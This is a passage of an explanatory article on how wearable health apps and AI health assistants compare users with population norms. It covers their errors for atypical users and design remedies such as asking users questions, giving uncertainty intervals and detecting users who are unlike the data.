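In another of their examples, a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The system answers that deep sleep makes up 12.7% of their sleep, below a recommended 20 to 25%, and that their readiness score is also too low. It asks good questions about when they go to bed and whether they feel rested, but only after giving this assessment. The answer gives the recommended range without mentioning age, although people get less deep sleep as they grow older.

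### What is on sale

In July 2026, OpenAI released health features in ChatGPT to adults in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. At launch, free users got the model GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that an Android version followed in November.

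OpenAI's examples mostly compare users' data with their own earlier data, such as a new lab result with previous ones. The announcement and the help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, don't mention any population that the assistant uses for comparison. Data from Oura, WHOOP and Garmin devices reach ChatGPT through Apple Health, and some of those companies' scores may not transfer. The assistant may therefore get a pulse reading without the personal range that the Oura app shows beside it.

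Google released a preview of its Health Coach in October 2025 and made it available worldwide in May 2026. Patel and Thng (2025) write in *How we are building the personal health coach* that it compares results with personal baselines and "population-level statistics", but they don't identify the population. The coach uses the age, sex, height and weight in the user's profile, along with logged menstrual cycles and any medical records the user shares. Google says the user's location also allows insights based on "local health and wellness standards", but doesn't name them. Location is a poor guide to some differences, such as the lower weight at which South Asian people develop diabetes.

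Samsung also offers a test version of a Health Assistant to some American owners of its watches, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*. Heydari and colleagues list Oura and WHOOP among the companies that offer digital coaches or advisers.

### An F for heart health

The journalist Geoffrey Fowler ran the best-known test of these products and described it in a January 2026 Washington Post column, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also published as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). He gave an early version of ChatGPT's health feature ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health and longevity. It gave him an F, which rose to a D when he connected his medical records. When he repeated the question many times, the grade varied between F and B.

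Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a fitness test to disprove the grade. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis baseless. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, gave Fowler a C on the same data and grades between C and B− when he repeated the question.

ChatGPT's clearest fault was treating a watch's estimates as measurements. It based much of the bad grade on VO2max, which Apple Watches have underestimated by 13% on average in independent tests. It also relied on heart rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be a main factor in the grade. Fowler's resting pulse readings shifted whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT treated those shifts as changes in his body.

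The assistant also failed to use information it already had. Across conversations, it lost track of Fowler's age, sex and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out his blood tests. Age and sex matter because they determine which fitness standard applies.

It is harder to show that the assistant used the wrong norm, because no standard scale runs from A to F and ChatGPT didn't explain where its cut-offs came from. It later described the grades as a blunt, rough reading of device data. The doctor was judging the risk of a heart attack, while the F reflected mainly fitness, so the grade and the doctor's reassurance conflict less than they seem to. Nobody measured Fowler's VO2max in a laboratory, so the size of the error is unknown.

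OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce such wide swings and was working to make answers more stable. The doctor ordered blood tests, including one for a protein linked to heart disease that neither assistant had suggested checking. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) asked whether the doctor had ordered a test mainly to reassure Fowler. If so, an unfounded grade led to extra medical care, as a false alarm from a watch can.

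Fowler tested one person's data on a version that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, substantially outperformed March's GPT-5.3 Instant on the company's health tests. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Fowler's test on the current version, so it is unclear whether the grades still vary widely. The day after the July launch, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* described a different error, but one case can't show how common such errors are.

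### Tests on common profiles

Google's research covers more people, but mostly people with common health problems. Heydari and colleagues started with 1,165 Fitbit wearers who had also taken blood tests. With clinicians, they identified the ten most common health profiles and picked five people at random for each. These 50 people supplied the data for most of the tests that human raters judged. The profiles include conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, but a patient with a rare disease or an unusual combination of conditions had little chance of being chosen.

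Five doctors compared the full system's health summaries for 30 of the people with the plain language model's. They judged that 96.4% of the system's summaries picked out what was clinically important, against 73.8% of the plain model's. The system's plans scored 66.5% for checking whether there was enough data to answer a question, while the plain model's scored 5.3%. A plain model that rarely checks its data would probably make the mistake Fowler saw, when the effect of a new watch was taken for a change in his heart.

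Lay people, the ones who ask about their own unusual readings, were worse than professionals at telling good answers from poor ones. The researchers had a language model play each of the 50 users in conversations with the full system and two simpler ones. Five health and coaching experts ranked the full system's answers best in 80% of cases, but 20 ordinary users of wearables did so in only 49%. The ordinary users saw little difference between the two simpler systems, while the experts ranked one of them last far more often than the other.

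All these figures come from Gemini 2.0 models, which Google has since replaced. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier for a lay person to spot.

### Estimates from a sensor model

Google researchers have also tried giving an assistant predictions from a model trained on sensor data. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, SensorFM, on recordings from five million people and used it to predict 35 things, including heart disease, insulin resistance and sleep disorders.

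To test whether SensorFM's predictions help an AI assistant, researchers had Gemini write three health summaries for each of 31 real people. One used wearable data alone, one added the predictions, and one added real measurements instead. Four clinicians rated each of the 93 summaries on five questions. They rated the summaries with predictions as more personal, better suited to the person's situation and safer than those based on wearable data alone. They did not rate them significantly lower than the summaries with real measurements.

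This result is promising for typical users, but a random sample of 31 people has a 53% chance of including nobody with a trait that occurs in one person in fifty. The predictions for unusual people may also be too close to their group's average. A simple model that used only facts such as age and sex did at least as well as SensorFM in 6 of the 30 tasks where the researchers compared them. In tasks of this kind, a prediction for a slim 30-year-old with insulin resistance is likely to resemble the usual value for slim 30-year-olds. If the assistant presents that prediction as a finding, the user can't tell that it wasn't measured.

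### What the standard tests cover

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built at Meta from the records of 200 real people, each with blood tests, personal details and up to 500 days of wearable readings. It has 4,084 questions with ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. For five measurements, such as resting pulse and sleep, the user's percentile in a larger group of wearers is available.

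In September, Lee and colleagues at Meta published test results for 14 models, which scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, with most below 60%. The models had trouble calculating answers from the raw readings, and even the stronger ones did clearly worse when a question combined several signals. A fair answer about an unusual reading often requires both calculating from raw readings and combining signals. Newer models have come out since then, so the best score is probably higher now.

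Even this benchmark leaves out hard cases, because the researchers wanted answers that a computer could verify. They excluded people whose data gave no clear answer and cases too close to a cut-off. This makes the marking reliable but removes some borderline users, for whom an assistant's judgement matters most.

Older benchmarks test even less. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight of them, most of which used synthetic data or existing datasets, and sorted 27,801 questions by type. In 86.6%, the model only had to look up a value, combine several or find a trend, as in "What was my step count yesterday?" Only 0.2% asked about faults in the data, such as missing or wrong values, and these rarely had a follow-up to check whether the model took the fault into account. A model could therefore score highly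 on these benchmarks and still mistake a difference caused by switching watches for a change in the user's health.

One of the eight was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations on which OpenAI reports progress. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that few of these conversations involved data people had tracked about themselves.

### Confidence in unusual cases

Doctors use the term "atypical presentation" for a common illness with unusual signs, such as a heart attack without chest pain. A healthy person with an unusual reading poses a similar problem. The runner's pulse of 42 suggests a heart rhythm fault, but the training and lack of symptoms suggest good health. Ideally, an assistant would become less certain when the evidence conflicts.

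In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had a model choose between diagnoses and state its confidence, across cases with evidence of varying strength. The model was right 93.5% of the time, and its confidence averaged 78.4%. It was less confident when information was missing, and more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

But the errors clustered in cases of one condition where the evidence was moderate and conflicting. There the model leaned toward the wrong diagnosis and was more confident than its accuracy justified. This can happen even when a model's average confidence is lower than its accuracy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are clear, and the model gets 98% of them right with a confidence of 80%. In the other 100, where the evidence conflicts, it gets 53% right with a confidence of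 64%. Its overall accuracy is then 93.5% and its average confidence 78.4%, as in the study, but it is overconfident by 11 percentage points in the conflicting cases.

Nazzal also compared several GPT models and found that the confidence of newer or stronger ones wasn't necessarily a better guide to whether their answers were right. The comparison was exploratory, and its task, choosing between set diagnoses, is simpler than discussing a week of watch data. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better models will solve this problem by themselves.

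### Same readings, different person

An assistant's answer should change only with details that matter medically. The user's sex changes what a given VO2max means, but spelling mistakes or an anxious tone don't. Researchers can test for unwanted changes by giving a model the same case many times and altering one detail, such as the patient's sex, ethnicity or writing style. Advice that shifts with sex or ethnicity should have a medical reason, and advice that shifts with spelling is an error. Each version needs many repeats, because a model whose grades swing from F to B will give different answers to identical patients by chance.

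Google's study did not test whether its system's answers would change, and change correctly, for a different user. Heydari and colleagues did ask 50 questions that mentioned the user's age, sex, race or a chronic illness, and 17 ordinary users preferred their system's answers for personalisation in 71.9% of comparisons. But each comparison was between two systems' answers to the same question, and the raters judged whether an answer seemed tailored to the person. The researchers acknowledge that their system might rely on stereotypes, or on medical research that included too few people from some groups. They left an audit with varied users for future work.

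### What an assistant can ask

An assistant has a large advantage over a fixed range because it can find out why a reading is unusual. It can ask the runner about training and fainting. For the lung patient at 90%, it can consider the diagnosis and use the clinic's limit of 88% instead of the general one. If a user's pulse falls after they start a beta blocker, the assistant can link the change to the medicine, while a personal baseline would be misleading for weeks. A user who knows they have the Duffy-null blood type can mention it when a neutrophil count looks low.

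OpenAI says it is improving its models' ability to ask for missing context, and ChatGPT users can enter or correct their conditions, medicines and family history. Fowler also found ChatGPT useful for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. That question compares him only with his own past, so it doesn't need a population norm.

Context helps an assistant only if the user knows it and reports it accurately. Most people don't know their Duffy blood type, and nobody can report an undiagnosed illness. Even a true answer can mislead. For example, someone with a pulse of 42 who jogs twice a week may say they are a runner. The assistant may then attribute the slow pulse to training, although so little exercise is unlikely to explain it. A fixed alert would at least go off if the pulse fell below 40.

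Records also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on a user's list after they have stopped taking it. If that medicine is a beta blocker, the assistant could mistake the user's ordinary pulse for a sign of a problem.

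## What should an app do when it does not fit its user?

An app that doesn't fit its user can alarm them about a harmless difference or reassure them when they should worry. The best response depends on what the app lacks. If it lacks a fact that the user knows, such as a medicine they take, it should ask. If it lacks a model for people who push a wheelchair, its maker has to build one. If nobody has data on people like the user, the app should show how uncertain its estimate is or leave out the verdict.

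### Alarm

Most people who track their sleep report no harm from it. *Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 461 Norwegians who had used a sleep app. Nearly half said they had learned a lot about their sleep, about one in six had become more worried about it, and 3% thought the app had made their sleep worse. (The article gives 17.8% for worry, but that is the figure for men alone.) *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (Dion, Porteous and colleagues, 2025) found that about 45% of 231 users in Canada reported a positive effect on their sleep and 4.5% a negative one.

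People with insomnia reported more negative effects in the Norwegian survey and in a study of young adults, *The use and subjective experience of sleep apps*. Surveys can't show whether the app caused the worry, because people who sleep badly have more to worry about, but an experiment can. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), 63 people with insomnia were given invented sleep results when they got up. By evening, those given bad results felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more tired (by 0.55) than those given good results. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022), an invented poor score had no detectable effect on how active healthy sleepers' minds were at bedtime or how well they thought they slept. That study tested only 54 people and measured different things,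 so the comparison is rough. Still, a bad score probably does little to the typical sleeper and more to someone who already sleeps badly.

Orthosomnia is doctors' term for an excessive preoccupation with sleep data. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* estimates that 3%, 9% or 14% of 523 people had it, depending on how much worry about sleep counts as excessive. Only tracker owners could meet the definition, so these figures can't show that trackers cause the problem.

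Heart rhythm alerts upset a larger share of the people who get them. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* followed up people whose Apple Watches had notified them of an irregular rhythm. Of the 76 people assessed, 32 reported anxiety about it. Of the 59 who sent in an electrocardiogram from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm at the time. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so some of the alerts may still have been right.

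Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023), in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, gave watches to stroke survivors for two weeks. Of the 15 people who got an alert, ten had no atrial fibrillation on a medical monitor worn at the same time. These ten did not become more anxious than people without alerts, but they rated their physical health lower than before and felt less able to manage their symptoms. The decline was largest among the five who got more than two false alerts. The researchers did not adjust for other differences between the groups, and the extra heartbeats that set off some alerts may themselves have made people feel worse.

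Alerts can also lead to medical care of doubtful value. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared matched patients with and without wearables from a group of 16,320 people with atrial fibrillation. Those with wearables had similar pulse rates but used more health care, including more procedures to destroy the heart tissue that causes the faulty rhythm. Matching can't rule out that people who buy wearables are more inclined to seek treatment.

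Moody, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, reviewed 27 studies. Surveys fairly consistently linked trackers with disordered eating, but experiments did not confirm the link. The three randomised trials recruited students or people seeking to lose weight, and none specifically recruited people with eating disorders. The trials are therefore fairly reassuring about typical users but provide little evidence about the people most at risk. Eikey (2021), in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, studied women in this at-risk group, who reported that the apps' focus on numbers triggered or worsened their symptoms.

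### Unwarranted reassurance

Wrong reassurance is harder to study, because a person who wrongly feels fine has no reason to complain. It could be common, since about a third of eligible people over 60 who get no alert from Apple's hypertension feature have high blood pressure. The insomnia experiment shows how it might work. People given invented good results felt more alert than people given invented bad ones, but did no better on a reaction test. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether the good results made people feel better or the bad ones made them feel worse.

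Reassurance does harm only if people believe the reading, and many do. *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* describes patients who use their devices to "self-diagnose" and to confirm what their symptoms suggest. In two studies cited in *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*, participants followed an app's calorie limit without question, and only some noticed that such apps often ignore individual needs. Karow (2026), in *Too Much Trust?*, describes an "accuracy perception gap" in wearables.

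Moving the threshold for an alert reduces the harm from either false alarms or missed problems but increases the harm from the other. An app can reduce both only by getting better information about the user or making its uncertainty clearer.

### Asking the user

The easiest way to get better information is to ask about conditions, medicines and mobility when the user sets up the app. A single answer can remove most of an error, as Apple's beta blocker setting does. Such questions would reach many of the people who need them. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023) found that models built on self-tracking data performed worst for women and people with diabetes, joint problems or high blood pressure, and most people with these conditions know they have them.

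Asking users about their health helps only if the app's maker can use the answers. A company with no data on people with joint problems can't correct their calorie counts, but it can warn them that the counts are unreliable. Answers also go out of date, so it may be better to ask when the data change, for instance when someone's resting pulse drops sharply within a few days. Asking about new medicines at that point would interrupt few users, and for a good reason.

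The main risk is to privacy. According to Undark's *Making Sense of Data From Wearable Health Trackers*, a 2026 commentary by the physician Shree Nadkarni, the American health privacy law largely leaves out data from consumer wearables. Companies can sell the data to brokers, and an employer or insurer could use them to infer someone's stress or sleeping habits. A list of illnesses would reveal even more. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, says in *How do we ensure our IoT products process personal information fairly?* that a maker is unlikely to be treating people fairly if its product collects information it doesn't need.

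During set-up, an app should ask only questions whose answers will change a reading, tell the user which reading, and keep the answers on the device where possible. Users who skip a question should get a less certain estimate, because if the app reads a blank as "no", it will treat people who skipped the question for privacy as typical users.

Makers also need some personal details to find out whom their products serve badly. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues point out in *(Un)fair devices* (2023) that privacy limits on such details can keep makers from finding out why a product makes errors for a particular group. A voluntary survey, kept separate from users' accounts, would give a maker much of what it needs.

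### A separate mode

Some users differ too much from the typical user for a correction to work, and the app needs another model for them. The Apple Watch has a wheelchair setting that counts pushes instead of steps and reminds the wearer to roll instead of stand. The setting changes what the watch measures, the goal and the wording, which correcting a step count could not do.

A separate mode needs its own training data and accuracy tests, and some features, such as Apple's cardio fitness estimate, still have no mode for wheelchair users. A mode suits people whose difference is constant, but someone who uses a wheelchair only on bad days needs to be able to switch from day to day without losing their history.

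Some evidence suggests that separate models are worth the effort. Yfantidou and colleagues reviewed 89 studies of phones and wearables that compared results between groups, and one in five had trained separate models for individuals or groups. In one example, models for particular countries or continents, partly adapted to each user, screened for depression better than a model that did not account for where people lived.

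### Naming the comparison group

An app that labels a woman's fitness "low" could instead tell her that it is lower than that of four in five women in their forties who took exercise tests, mostly in American laboratories. This takes one line of text. It helps people who know that they differ from the group, such as a woman with multiple sclerosis, who can see that the comparison wasn't made for her, but not someone with an undiagnosed illness, who has no reason to doubt the comparison.

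The extra line would also help doctors. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) complains that such features can be useless when a user talks to a professional. The AMA's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* describes a survey of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries, which found that no more than 6% in any country had fully integrated wearable data into their work. A doctor can judge "eight beats above your own average for the last 28 nights" but can do little with "outside your typical range".

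Yfantidou and colleagues also want makers to disclose changes to their models, because a new way of estimating heart rate can shift everyone's reported resting pulse. A dated note on the graph would stop users from mistaking an update for a change in their bodies. Readiness and sleep scores are harder to explain because, as Nadkarni notes, each company can weight the inputs differently, without checking the score against anything that independently predicts disease.

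### Showing an interval

An app can show a range of likely values instead of a single number, for example a VO2max between 27 and 45 instead of 36. It should also state what share of users' true values are meant to lie inside their ranges, such as 90%. The share that actually do is called the coverage.

With conformal prediction, a maker can keep that promise using any model, however poor. The maker measures the true values for a calibration group of n people whose data it did not use to train the model. It then calculates the size of the model's error for each person and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it takes the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Every new user gets their own estimate plus or minus that error.

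With 1,000 people, this is the 901st error. If a new user comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 901st is therefore 901/1,001, or about 90%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate, though an inaccurate model produces wide intervals.

But the promise holds only on average across all users. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 have a chronic illness that makes the model less accurate, and that the 901st error is 6 mL. An interval of 6 mL either side could then cover 95% of the healthy people but only 70% of the ill ones.

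| | People | Errors of 6 mL or less | Coverage with ±6 mL for everyone | Interval from the group's own errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 761 | 95% | ±5 mL | 90% |
| Chronically ill | 200 | 140 | 70% | ±9.5 mL | 90% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 901 | 90% | | 90% |

The app can fix this by sorting each group's errors separately. It then uses the 721st smallest of the healthy group's 800 errors and the 181st smallest of the ill group's 200. Ill users get a wider interval that reaches the promised 90% coverage, and healthy users get a narrower one.

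Group-wise intervals need enough measured people in every group. For 90% coverage, the minimum is nine, and the largest of the nine errors then sets the interval's width. The 90% holds on average over many possible sets of nine, but about one set in seven would give an interval that covers less than 80% of the group. With fewer than nine people, the maker has too little data for the method to give a finite interval.

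Shrinkage toward the mean makes intervals less reliable for people far from the average, and separate groups can't fix this. In the earlier example of a watch whose signals explained 70% of the variation in VO2max, a 90% interval would extend about 9 mL either side of the estimate. It would contain the true value for 95% of people whose VO2max was the average of 35, but for only 63% of people whose VO2max was 60. The app can't give very fit people their own interval because it can't identify them.

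Users may well ignore wide intervals. An interval of 9 mL either side spans nearly four of Google's fitness levels for men in their forties, so an accurate label would be something like "between fair and excellent". An interval is more useful when the app relates it to a decision. For example, the man of 65 whose true VO2max of 17 is below Apple's alert limit has an estimate of 21, with an interval from 12 to 30. The app could tell him that the watch can't rule out low fitness but an exercise test could. Many healthy men of his age would see the same message, so the app should show it beside the reading, not as a notification.

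### Recognising an unfamiliar user

Conformal intervals are valid only for people like those in the calibration group, so the software needs to detect users who are unlike them. It can do this by measuring how far a user's data lie from the training data. The distance has to be based on several readings together, because values that are ordinary separately can be very unusual in combination.

Suppose resting pulse and pulse while walking have a correlation of 0.8, so people with a low resting pulse usually have a low walking pulse too. Let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which a user differs from the average on each. The squared distance from the centre of the data is

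d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

where 1.6 is twice the correlation and 0.36 is 1 − 0.8². Someone 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a d² of 2.5. If the readings follow bell curves, 29% of people are at least that far out. A keen swimmer with cerebral palsy might have a resting pulse 1.5 standard deviations below average and, because walking takes a lot of effort, a walking pulse 1.5 above. Each reading alone would be unremarkable, but d² is 22.5, and only about one person in 77,000 would be so far out. The app has good reason to doubt its fitness estimate for this user.

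Another way to detect a poor fit is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare their predictions. The predictions tend to be similar for users like those in the data and to differ for others, because all the models were trained on similar people. A cycle tracker can use an even better check by comparing each forecast with the date the period starts. After several large errors, it should stop showing exact dates.

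All these methods can miss people. Data from someone on a beta blocker doesn't look unusual, for example, so the app has to ask about the drug. The methods also flag people whom the model serves well. Suppose the model fails for 20 of 1,000 users, and the detector flags 12 of those 20 and 5% of the rest. It then flags 61 people, and the model works for 49 of them. With that many false alarms, a flag justifies asking the user a question but not taking away their readings.

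Laboratory tests before release can miss groups of people whom a model misfits. In the review by Yfantidou and colleagues, about 30% of the laboratory studies found no differences between groups, compared with about 5% of studies in daily life. The reviewers therefore recommend checking models after release, but they acknowledge that this is hard when nobody records what actually happened. For example, developers usually train fall detectors on young people pretending to fall, and the maker learns of an older person's undetected fall only if the user reports it.

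### Declining to answer

An app can withhold a result when the signal is too weak or the user is too different from the people it was built for. In the study of stroke survivors, 19 of the 35 false alerts came from people with a normal rhythm and a noisy signal, so a stricter rule for noisy signals could have prevented up to about half of the false alerts.

The strongest objection to withholding a result is that this happens mostly to the people the product already serves worst. If a watch gives no reading in 5% of attempts for most users and 40% for people with dark skin, its published accuracy covers only the readings that were easy to take. The product then looks better than it is, and the maker has less reason to improve the sensor. Makers should therefore publish how often their products withhold results in each group, next to the accuracy figures.

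An app should also refuse only after its developers have tried to improve it. Tran and colleagues reran their recordings through a new algorithm that cleaned up noisy signals and was trained on 60 times as much data. False alerts fell from 35 to 6, and the number of people who got one fell from ten to two. The original algorithm's training data had included only six people with the early heartbeats that caused some of the false alerts.

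An app can often show the data without labelling it normal or abnormal, since an estimate that is always too high can still show a change. How readily an app should withhold a result depends on how much harm a wrong one could do. A rough step count is better than none, because an error does little harm. But wrongly marking a day as not fertile can lead to an unwanted pregnancy, so an app that can't predict someone's cycles should not mark any day as safe. Whenever an app withholds a result, it has to say so and explain why, because users easily mistake a missing result for a good one.

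### Letting users correct or switch off a comparison

Users sometimes know more than the app does. The runner with a resting pulse of 42 can lower the alert limit on an Apple Watch, and the lung patient would benefit from a field for the clinic's oxygen limit of 88%. Such settings cost the maker little and prevent daily alarms.

Adjustable limits also let people silence warnings they need. Moody and colleagues cite research showing that users of diet apps commonly find ways around warnings about eating too little, and that some find the warnings motivating. A corrected limit should therefore expire after some months and ask for confirmation, and an app could require a reason before anyone moves a limit into a range that is dangerous for nearly everyone.

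Switching off a score or a ranking carries much less risk than switching off a safety limit. Someone with insomnia who hides the sleep score no longer sees a number that may make them feel worse, and the app can keep recording their sleep in case a doctor wants to see it. Makers could offer this choice at set-up to anyone who reports insomnia or an eating disorder, instead of leaving them to find it in the settings after a score has started to upset them.
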